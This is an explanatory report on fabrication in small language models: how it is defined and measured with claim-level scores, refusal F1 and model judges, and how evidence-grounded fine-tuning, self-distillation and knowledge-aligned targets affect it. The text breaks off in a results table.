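# Reducing fabrication in small language models through fine-tuning on evidence-grounded data

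## Fabrication, small language models and supplied evidence

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its input often includes documents to answer from, such as passages, records or notes, which are called the supplied evidence. A fabrication is any statement in the output that this evidence does not support or, when the input has no documents, an invented fact. Small language models are especially prone to inventing facts because they store few of them. One remedy is to train such a model further on examples where the input contains the evidence and the answer either stays within that evidence or is a refusal.

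### What counts as small, and why organisations run small models

A language model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers have not agreed on a line between small and large models. Shirali, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing*, found that some published definitions set an upper bound of roughly five to ten billion parameters, while others depend on whether a model runs at a practical speed on consumer hardware. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of putting small models into a mobile app, sets the limit at three billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, defines small models by the hardware they run on and concludes that most models below ten billion parameters qualified in 2025. A workable definition combining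 both criteria is that a small language model has up to roughly ten billion parameters and runs on a single ordinary GPU (the graphics processor that does most AI computation) or on a personal device.

The hardware criterion has since loosened, because storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the memory a model needs. Google lists its Gemma 4 E4B model at 17.9 GB with 16 bits per weight and 4.5 GB with four. In July 2026 the company PrismML announced a model of 27 billion parameters that takes up 3.9 GB, small enough for an iPhone 17 Pro (*Announcing Bonsai 27B*, 2026). Running on a phone therefore no longer implies a low parameter count, which is what most directly affects how many facts a model can hold.

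Cost is one reason to choose a small model. According to the NVIDIA paper, a seven-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to serve as one with 70 to 175 billion parameters, and fine-tuning a small model takes only a few GPU-hours. The paper argues for small models, so its figures may be biased, but it is not disputed that small models cost less. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) describes a tuned model of 360 million parameters that fits in under 0.3 GB and extracts a relation between two entities in about 18 milliseconds on a consumer GPU, or 120 on an ordinary processor.

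Privacy is another reason to run a model locally. *lm-Meter* (2025), a study of response times on phones, names patient data, financial data and proprietary company documents as the material that organisations have most reason to keep off other people's servers, and cites HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, as one source of pressure to do so. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* warns that logs, unsecured disks and telemetry can still expose the data when the model runs locally. These organisations usually hold the documents that an answer should rest on, so supplying evidence to the model suits them.

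### Why a small model invents

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights, with no document in the input. Researchers measure it with closed-book questions, which omit the evidence that open-book questions supply. Closed-book scores fall steeply as models shrink. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary models scored 12.5% on LAMA, a test of factual recall, at 135 million parameters, 20.8% at 360 million and 34.7% at 1.7 billion. Pandey's *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) used harder questions and reports 1.3% correct at 360 million parameters, 9.0% at 1.5 billion, 13.6% at three billion and 18.5% at seven billion. Pandey accepted only exact matches, which excludes some correct but wordy answers, though hardly enough to change the trend.

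When a model answers a closed-book question wrongly, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be stored but not recalled. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by giving each model a Wikipedia text cut off just before a fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model supplied it in most attempts, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the text. The largest commercial models had stored nearly all the facts but had difficulty recalling them. For Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, 85% of the facts were neither stored nor otherwise known, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Better prompting can sometimes recover stored facts, but a one-billion-parameter model has few to recover.

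Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put the relation into a formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, checked the results with an automated service and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for being real and relevant. For 16 of the models, from one billion to 405 billion parameters, the scores roughly follow

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

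where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how often the topic occurs in training text), and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fitted values are α = 1.48 and β = 0.46. A model ten times larger therefore gains about as much as it would on a topic with some 1,600 times the literature. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation. It describes a correlation, and only for references, but it gives a usable expectation: a small model will be weakest on obscure subjects, and an employer's internal rules are about as obscure as a subject can be.

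When a language model lacks a fact, it still assigns probabilities to the next token, and a sentence of the right form can be highly probable whatever its content. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model that Smith and colleagues tested, produced 215 references, of which 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Among references from a Llama model with eight billion parameters, 30% were fully verifiable, compared with 72% from one with 405 billion.

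Small models often give a wrong answer when they could decline to answer. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, reported that Qwen3.5 4B got 12.8% of the questions right on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its hallucination rate was 80%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on four in five of the questions it did not get right. Its overall score, in which wrong answers count against right ones, was −57. In December 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a much higher score, −2, for MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a newer compact model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB that stores 15 billion parameters and uses fewer than three billion for each token. A score can rise because a model knows more or because it declines more often, and the score alone does not show which.

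A model given a passage that contains the answer does not need to recall the answer from memory. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small models with and without such a passage. Accuracy rose sharply at every size when the passage was supplied, and the smallest models gained most. Pandey found far smaller gains. Even a model that reads its passage well may add information the passage does not contain.

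### Faithfulness and factuality

Researchers usually call all of this hallucination, a word that covers failures of both faithfulness and factuality. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as consistency with the source provided, and factuality as agreement with the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divide errors the same way. An answer can have one property without the other. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in summaries, a passage states that water has a smell, so an answer that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful to the passage.

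A more ordinary example is a company that gives a model its staff-leave policy and lets employees ask about it. The whole policy reads:

> Full-time employees receive 25 days of paid annual leave per calendar year. They may carry up to five unused days into the next year and must use them by 31 March. Leave of more than ten consecutive days needs a manager's approval.

One employee asks about unused days, which the policy covers. Another asks about parental leave, which it does not.

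| Question | Answer from the model | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many unused days can I carry into next year? | Up to five, and you must use them by 31 March. | Supported |
| How much paid parental leave do I get? | You get 16 weeks of paid parental leave. | Fabricated |
| How much paid parental leave do I get? | The leave policy does not cover parental leave. | Proper refusal |

The fabricated answer is as fluent as the supported one, and an employee who has not read the policy cannot tell them apart. If the company does grant 16 weeks, under a separate document that the model never received, the answer is factual but still a fabrication, because the model had no support for it and would have produced it just as readily if the true figure were six. If the company raised the carry-over limit to eight days last month and nobody updated the policy, "up to five" is faithful to the policy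 but false. Training in faithfulness cannot correct this error, because it comes from the outdated document.

Faithfulness is a practical goal because a checker can judge it from the input and output alone, without independent knowledge of the company. A model that declined every question would never fabricate, but it would be useless to the first employee, whose answer is in the policy. Declining when the evidence contains the answer is called over-refusal, and any fair evaluation has to count it alongside fabrication.

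### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training an existing model on pairs of inputs and target answers to make it more likely to produce those answers. In an evidence-grounded pair, the input x contains a question and evidence, and the target y is either an answer the evidence supports or a refusal. For example, the leave policy and the question about unused days are paired with the supported answer, while the same policy and the question about parental leave are paired with the refusal.

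The training program feeds the input and the target through the model and reads off the probability that the model gave to each target token, given the input and the target tokens before it. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The sum includes only the target's tokens. If the model gives the token "five" a probability of 0.05, that token adds about 3.0 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.1. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this over many pairs. The policy and the question add no terms to the loss, so it does not directly reward the model for reproducing them. Training is meant to make the target more probable when the model is given that policy and question.

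The formula does not compare the target with the evidence. If the target for the parental-leave question had been "16 weeks", the same procedure would have raised the probability of that answer just as efficiently. Whether SFT teaches a model to stay within its documents therefore depends on the training pairs. Targets that state facts absent from both the input and the model's weights can teach it to invent facts.

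Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of values to train by freezing each original weight matrix W and learning two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million weights, a LoRA of rank 8 trains about 65,000 values. QLoRA applies LoRA to a model whose frozen weights are compressed to save memory. This matters on a single GPU because fine-tuning, according to Google, needs drastically more memory than running a model.

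### Weights, prompts and documents

Fine-tuning changes the weights. A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the instructions, or change the documents that reach the model.

A prompt guardrail is an instruction that forbids unsupported statements. For the leave policy, it might be to answer from the policy alone and to say when the policy lacks the answer. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, measured the effect of a guardrail on a system that rewrites résumés to suit a job advertisement. The guardrail reduced the share of rewritten résumés containing at least one claim that the original did not support from 96.7% to 50.0%, and the average number of such claims per résumé from 6.80 to 0.92. The system used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large model, so size alone does not prevent fabrication even when the evidence is in the input. The result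 does not show how well a small model would follow the same instruction.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. Pandey notes that pairing a small model with a good search system appeals most on personal devices, on tight budgets and where data are private. In the example, retrieval could find the separate document on parental leave, which would make the second employee's question answerable. If no such document exists, the search will still return something, perhaps the annual-leave policy, and the model will still have a question that its input doesn't answer.

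The remedies act at different points, so a company can combine them by retrieving passages, instructing the model to keep to them, and using a model fine-tuned to do so. A guardrail takes a few sentences and an afternoon of testing. Retrieval needs a searchable collection that someone keeps current. Fine-tuning needs hundreds or thousands of good training pairs, and the company usually has to train again whenever it changes its base model. Whether fine-tuning is worth this work depends on whether training on evidence-grounded pairs reduces fabrication in small models at all, how the reduction compares with what a guardrail or retrieval achieves, and which errors remain after training or result from it.

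## How fabrication is measured

One sentence can contain both a supported statement and an invented one, so the number of fabrications depends on the unit counted. Researchers count single claims, whole outputs or refusals, and a method can look much better by one measure than by another.

### Splitting an answer into claims

*FActScore* (2023) established the usual way of scoring longer answers. The evaluator splits an answer y into atomic claims, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every claim against a source:

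f(y) = (claims in y that the source supports) / (all claims in y)

A model's score is the average of f, the fraction of an answer's claims that the input supports, over the questions it answers. Suppose a model is given a leave policy and writes that employees can carry over up to five unused days, must use them by 31 March, and need a manager's approval for the carry-over. The policy supports the first two claims, but it requires a manager's approval only for leave of more than ten consecutive days. The third claim is therefore a fabrication, and f is 2/3.

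Language models now do most of this work. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking program in which a model rewrites each sentence of an answer as claims that make sense alone, keeping every negation, quantity, date and hedge. The model works without the evidence at this stage, so the evidence cannot influence the wording. A judge model then compares each claim with overlapping blocks of 25 sentences from the evidence, and afterwards with the whole evidence text, because support for one claim may lie in sentences far apart. The judge labels each claim as entailed, contradicted or baseless. One contradicted or baseless claim is enough to flag the answer. The procedure costs about one US cent per answer.

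*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the assumptions behind the score: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Real documents often violate these assumptions. For example, an invented deadline lowers f by the same amount as an invented pleasantry, even though the deadline can make an employee lose five days of leave and the pleasantry is harmless. The splitting step can also fail. *GANDR* (2026) describes a tool for auditing legal answers and notes that its human annotators labelled the claims the tool had extracted, so they could not notice any it had missed.

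The score also does not account for what an answer leaves out. A model can raise f by writing less or by answering only easy questions. In the second case, averages over answered questions compare models on different sets of questions. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), the average for a base model that rarely refused could include up to 128 questions with insufficient evidence, which a more cautious model would have skipped.

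### Claims per output and affected outputs

Let uᵢ be the number of unsupported claims in output i, out of N outputs. Two common measures are

unsupported claims per output = (1/N) Σ uᵢ

share of outputs affected = (number of outputs with uᵢ ≥ 1) / N

The average number of unsupported claims per output can fall sharply while many outputs still contain at least one. In Takano's résumé experiment, the prompt guardrail cut unsupported claims per résumé by 86%, but half of the résumés still contained at least one. Dividing the mean by the share of résumés affected gives about seven unsupported claims per affected résumé before the guardrail and about 1.8 after it, and a résumé with two invented qualifications is still unusable. Longer outputs are more likely to contain a fabrication. If each claim independently has a 97% chance of being supported, an output of 20 claims has only a 54% chance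 of being free of fabrication (0.97²⁰).

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models. For *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked every unsupported span of text in 2,965 answers from each of six models. Llama-2-13B produced more unsupported spans than Mistral-7B (3,799 against 3,562) but fewer answers containing them (1,677 against 1,953). Mistral would therefore be preferable for someone who has to correct every error, and Llama for someone who discards any answer with an error. Longer answers tended to contain more unsupported spans, so *RAGTruth* also reports spans per hundred words. If the count is not adjusted for length, a method that only shortens answers can appear to make them more faithful.

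### Exact match

For short answers, many researchers use exact match, the share of outputs identical to a reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. It is easy to compute and needs no judge, but it is crude. If the reference is "five", then "up to five days" scores zero. A looser version accepts any output that contains the reference, so it would accept "five, and the company pays out the rest" even though the second half is invented. Exact match measures correctness, and a low score does not distinguish fabrications from misreadings, refusals or correct answers worded differently.

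### Refusal precision, recall and F1

Measuring refusals requires a test set that includes questions the evidence cannot answer. For example, in a test set of 100 questions, 20 of them unanswerable, a model might refuse 16 of the unanswerable questions and 8 of the answerable ones.

| | Model refuses | Model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence lacks the answer | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Evidence contains the answer | 8 | 72 | 80 |

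Refusal precision = correct refusals / all refusals = 16/24 = 0.67

Refusal recall = correct refusals / all unanswerable questions = 16/20 = 0.80

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

The four answers to unanswerable questions are fabrications. The eight refusals of answerable questions are over-refusals, a rate of 8/80, or 10%. A model that refused every question would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33.

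F1 does not measure whether the 72 remaining answers are right, and it depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. If half of the 100 questions were unanswerable and the model still refused 80% of those and 10% of the rest, its precision would be 0.89 and its F1 0.84. F1 scores from test sets with different mixes are therefore not comparable. Recall and the over-refusal rate are less sensitive to the mix.

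### Finding facts and inventing them

The largest test of this kind is Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026). A program filled a database with entities and facts, then used templates to produce documents from it. Because the database determined what the documents contained, Roig knew the right answer to every question and could score outputs automatically, without human labels or a judge model. The study tested 35 open-weight models, from one billion to 480 billion parameters, on inputs of about 32,000 tokens, and many of them also on 128,000 or 200,000. Each model answered eight times at each of four temperatures (a setting for how random the output is). The runs totaled 172 billion tokens.

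Roig scored grounding and fabrication separately. Grounding is accuracy on questions whose answer appears in a single document. Fabrication is the error rate on questions about entities that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document omits. Questions that required combining documents went into another category, because a wrong total may come from bad arithmetic rather than fabrication.

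At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equally good at finding facts, with grounding scores of 91.5% and 90.2%, but their fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%. A benchmark made up only of answerable questions would not have shown this difference. Roig concludes that finding facts and avoiding fabrication are distinct abilities that can vary independently. They are still somewhat related, since all seven models with fabrication rates below 10% also had grounding scores above 91%.

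The median model fabricated on about a quarter of the trap questions. Among small models, an updated version of Qwen3 4B had the lowest rate, at 25.3%, and Granite 4.0 H Tiny had the highest, at 78.3%. With 200,000 tokens of input, all 11 models tested had rates of at least 10%. These rates were measured at each model's best temperature, so a company that picks a temperature in advance will probably see somewhat higher rates. The results are also limited to synthetic documents in English.

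Roig suggests that developers train resistance to fabrication separately from the ability to find facts, because a model's family predicted its fabrication rate better than its size did. In the Llama 3.1 family, the rate was 40.0% at eight billion parameters, 49.5% at 70 billion and 26.5% at 405 billion. The two versions of Qwen3 4B are also consistent with the suggestion, since the update fabricates less than half as often with the same number of parameters. *PhantomFill* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Claude models asked to complete forms with required fields that the input gave no basis for filling. Haiku, the smallest, refused in all 40 trials, while the larger Sonnet fabricated in 90% of its trials.

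This remains an inference, because neither Roig's work nor *PhantomFill*'s comparison involved training a model. Finished models differ in data, architecture and many stages of training, so any of these could account for the gap. Testing the idea requires training the same model with and without evidence-grounded pairs and comparing the results.

### RAGTruth and its missing labels

Trap questions do not reveal unsupported details that a model adds to an otherwise correct answer, so people have to read the answers to find them. RAGTruth, a widely used collection, contains 17,790 answers checked this way, including answers to questions about web passages, descriptions of businesses and news summaries. Two annotators marked each answer independently, and a third reviewed it if they differed considerably. They counted a detail missing from the evidence as an error even if it might be true. The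 two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans. The annotators found at least one error in 43.1% of all answers, including 29.1% of those for question answering and 68.6% of business descriptions.

Yu and colleagues rechecked the 2,675 answers in RAGTruth's test set. A language model first compared each answer with its evidence and disagreed with the original labels in 1,546 cases. Two of the researchers then reviewed each case. They found at least one unsupported span in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked none. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many affected answers and 3.1 times as many spans as the original labels. An earlier recheck of 408 answers, RAGTruth++, raised the number of spans from 86 to 865.

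Many of the missed errors are small. One source reported that an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and five crew, but the answer gave "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another answer changed a plaintiff's name from Joe Doe to the more familiar John Doe. Generalisations that go further than the source are the largest group, at 39% of the added spans. Statements that turn a tentative inference into a fact make up another 18%.

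Published rates that use the original labels are therefore much too low, because the 676 answers make up a quarter of the test set. Multiplying every old rate by 1.68 would not correct them, since the rate for business descriptions would become 115%. The missed errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A model that makes subtle errors may have benefited more from the old labels than one that makes blatant errors, so rankings are uncertain too. The original labels also distort scores for error detectors. Niu and colleagues reported that GPT-4 Turbo caught 97.9% of the answers labeled as containing errors, but that only 46.9% of the answers it flagged had that label. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real errors that the labels missed.

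The new labels also have weaknesses. A language model chose which cases to review again, and the reviewers later used the new labels to test a detector they had developed. However, they also checked 70 of the cases that had not been chosen and found over 98% correctly labeled. RAGTruth++, from a separate group, supports the same conclusion.

Independent evidence also suggests that human readers let small errors through. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five models rate individual sentences in summaries to which people had given one overall label. Under the strict rule for such labels, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels followed the average of the sentence ratings more closely than the strict rule, whichever of the five models supplied the ratings. On the other two, this held for three of the five models.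 People seem to accept a summary that is mostly right. On one benchmark, all five models flagged the same sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had passed, and a reviewer who examined 28 such sentences confirmed that 22 were unfaithful. RAGTruth's annotators marked spans instead of giving one overall verdict, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation there.

Researchers can avoid this labelling by planting errors, but planted errors are too easy to find. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on several benchmarks. The detectors reached an F1 of 99.6% where a model had been told to hallucinate, but only 66% to 69% where the errors arose naturally.

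### Model judges

Since human reading is slow and expensive, most studies use a model, called a judge, to decide whether each claim is supported. The judge is usually a large general model and sometimes a small one trained for checking. It needs the evidence in its input. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested three judges on 1,100 claims with human labels. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims, so guessing gives 0.5. Without the source document, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587; with it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795, and false alarms on supported claims fell from 43% to 15%. A judge with 15% false alarms and a balanced accuracy in that higher range still passes between 26% and 30% of unsupported claims.

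Errors of this size distort comparisons. If a judge catches a share r of unsupported claims and wrongly flags a share a of supported ones, a true rate t appears as

observed rate = r·t + a·(1 − t)

Suppose a judge flags 72% of fabricated answers and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. If a model's true fabrication rate fell from 30% to 10%, the measured rate would fall from 32% to 21%, so a reduction of two thirds would look like one of about a third. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same before and after training, which may not be true if training also changes how the answers read.

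Many disagreements between judges and people concern borderline claims. In *GANDR*, the tool found 87.5% of the claims that law-trained annotators thought needed attention, but it matched their exact verdict (supported, partial, unsupported or miscited) only 45.8% of the time. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compared a judge with two annotators on 70 clinical claims paired with quotations. Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were between neighbouring labels, such as "fully" and "partially" supported. Given identical outputs, a study that counts partial support as support will report less fabrication than one that does not.

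Judges also differ in how lenient they are. On RAGTruth++, the program that Yu and colleagues built let through 28% of the affected answers with GPT-4o mini and under 2% with GLM-4.7. Some judges are stricter than people. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* was stricter than the annotator in all 14 disagreements. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, the judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. No single correction would suit every judge. A judge that misses less can also raise more false alarms. On the whole relabelled test set, switching from GPT-4o mini to GLM-4.7 raised recall from 0.920 to 0.992 but lowered precision from 0.781 to 0.663, so the program flagged about 27% more answers.

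A judge that ranks well on one benchmark may rank poorly on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judges and 541,000 judgments, reports that a judge's rank changed by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. Judges that gave the same verdict when asked again often strongly favoured answers in a particular position. The safest course is to use the same judge for all the systems being compared and to check a sample of its verdicts on the actual task by hand.

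Bias towards a judge's own model family is harder to establish. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) cites several studies in which models preferred their own outputs, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that related models may share blind spots and so inflate each other's scores. Two recent tests found little such bias. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), three judges showed no systematic preference for their own families, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly stricter with its own outputs. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that a DeepSeek judge gave higher scores than a Gemini judge by about the same margin whether or not the outputs came from a DeepSeek model, so the difference reflected general leniency rather than favouritism. However, neither test measured faithfulness to documents. The risk is worth checking in fine-tuning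 studies where the same large model writes the training answers and judges the small model trained on them, because an error that the large model does not recognise can pass through both steps.

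## How ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to invent facts

Many fine-tuning datasets pair questions with answers but include no documents. Suppose a company trains a small model on such pairs from its staff handbook. One pair asks how many unused leave days an employee can carry over, and its target is "Up to five, and you must use them by 31 March." The leave policy was not in the large body of text used for the model's original training (pre-training), and it is not in the input either. The model therefore has no basis for choosing "five" over "three" or "ten", but the loss still falls when "five" becomes more probable.

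### The same target without and with its evidence

*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023), which expands on a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, describes two possible results. The model may memorise this one answer, which does little harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or, because the answer had no basis in anything the model knew, it may learn to state plausible figures with confidence when answering other questions too. If the model already knows the fact, the same training strengthens its recall, but developers rarely know which facts a model has learned.

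Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, put the habit into a formula. A model that cannot predict the individual answers to a set U of unfamiliar training questions can still lower its total loss with one "blind guess", a distribution P over answers that ignores the question:

P* = argmin over P of Σ_{i∈U} loss(P, yᵢ)

The SFT loss on unfamiliar questions is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar training examples. If "five" is the answer to a quarter of the unfamiliar training questions about days, the model learns to give "five" a probability of about a quarter on any unfamiliar question of that kind.

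Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions to test how unfamiliar training examples affect a model's guesses. In one training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The trained model favoured the right letter on familiar test questions, but its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. A model whose training answers were all evenly spread moved towards an even spread over the four letters. The answers given to unfamiliar questions in training thus shape what a model invents, and if those answers are refusals, it learns to refuse.

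When the input includes the leave policy, the model can lower the loss on the same target by finding the carry-over rule and copying the number "five" from it. That procedure would also work on another company's policy with a limit of eight days. Goldberg draws this distinction too, and describes supervised training as very effective for tasks grounded in a supplied text.

Goldberg did not test the argument with an experiment. One reader objected in the comments that OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, showed supervised fine-tuning reducing hallucination. Researchers have since tested the closed-book half of the argument in detail.

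### Known and unknown facts in the training data

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They took short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and measured which ones Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer. For each question, they prompted the model with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and 36% of the facts fell into this group. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pre-training.

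The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate development questions peaked after five to ten epochs, or passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples were nearly harmless, and removing them hardly changed the results. Accuracy fell as the model went on to learn them. A linear formula fitted to all the training runs explains 86% of the variation in test accuracy, in percent:

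accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the facts in the training set are unknown to the model, the formula implies that learning all of them rather than none lowers accuracy by about four points. Measured accuracy with such a set fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The model also made more errors on kinds of question that were not in the training set, though the effect was less than half as large. When all the facts in the training set were unknown, accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8% over the same interval.

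Even a short training run can reduce a model's factual accuracy, so early stopping does not always prevent the damage. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for five Llama models trained for a single epoch. On facts that LLaMA-3-8B had never completed correctly, training with 1,920 examples left its accuracy 8.9 points lower than training with 240. At 1,920 examples, the model averaged 45.5% after training on those facts and 57.5% after training on facts it had completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time. Accuracy peaked at 240 examples for every kind of fact, so unfamiliar facts are not the only cause of damage, but the decline was steepest with them.

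Gekhman and colleagues got their highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, by training on facts that the model recalled under some prompts but not others. Training only on facts it always recalled gave 40.5%, mainly because the model then did worse on facts it recalled less reliably.

### Protecting what the model already knows

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tracked its accuracy on other known facts held out of training. In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. When they left out the unknown facts,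 held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the unknown facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, ending 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

Their remedy, self-distillation, penalises the model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself. It has three steps:

1. Train the base model for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learns the format and nothing new.
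2. Save a frozen copy of this model, called the teacher.
3. Continue training on the known and unknown facts together, with a second term in the loss:

L = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss. L_distill is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the current model's probabilities for the next token, averaged over the tokens of the training examples. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1. L_task pulls the model towards the new answer, while L_distill resists any other change in its predictions. Both terms use the same training examples, so the method needs none of the original pre-training data.

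| Training method (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Only attention layers trained | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Standard SFT, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

With self-distillation, the score dropped only about two points from its peak, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. LoRA, the usual choice on a single GPU, prevented only about a third of the drop. Training only the attention layers, which move information between token positions, taught the model the format but almost no facts. This could suit a developer who wants to change how a model answers and will supply the facts in documents.

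Ordinary instruction data did less damage. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts appear only incidentally. With standard SFT, held-out accuracy ended at 79.5%, 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 below the untrained model. With self-distillation, it ended at 85.2%. The test had 229 questions, so a gap of a point or two means little. A dataset in which half the facts are new to the model is a severe case, though closed-book questions about a company's internal rules could be worse.

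### Limiting targets to what the model knows

A developer can also leave the training procedure alone and change the targets. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, call this knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. Let C(y | x) be the factual claims in target y that input x does not already supply, and let K be the facts the base model knows. A training pair is knowledge-aligned if

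C(y | x) ⊆ K

An open-book target that only restates its evidence always meets this condition, because C(y | x) is empty. Becker and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the input contains only a request and the model has to supply the facts. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant, a set of crowd-written conversations, and compared several ways of estimating K.

FLAME, an earlier method, replaces the original target with the base model's own answer, on the assumption that this answer will contain only facts the model has learned. Base models also fabricate, so Becker and colleagues added a check called Evidence Rewrite. The base model drafts a long answer to each factual prompt. GPT-4o mini splits the draft into claims, compares them with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and writes a new target from the supported claims, or a refusal if too little remains.

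Evidence Rewrite uses Wikipedia passages only to filter the training targets. Unlike in open-book training, the input is still the bare prompt, so the model gets no practice in reading documents and still has to answer from its weights. The filter can keep only claims that the base model produced itself, whereas an open-book target can rest on a document that is new to the model.

Recall Rewrite removes claims the base model doesn't appear to know from the original human-written target, without using outside evidence. GPT-5 mini splits the target into claims and writes five questions for each factual one. The base model answers each question twice without documents. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the target without the unknown claims, or as a refusal. About 79% of the factual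 claims counted as known.

The comparison also included UNIT-cut, which removes claims the model is unsure of. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes how UNIT-cut takes the model's most likely alternatives to each token of a claim and has a second model judge whether each alternative would preserve or contradict the claim's meaning.

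Becker and colleagues tested the models on WildHalu prompts about 500 real-world entities and on requests for biographies of 500 people. Neither test gives the models documents to work from. A checker compares their claims with web pages or Wikipedia afterwards, so the results measure factuality rather than faithfulness to a source.

| Training targets (Qwen 3 4B) | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biography: claims supported | Biography: refusals |
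|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 2 | 36.0% | 4 |
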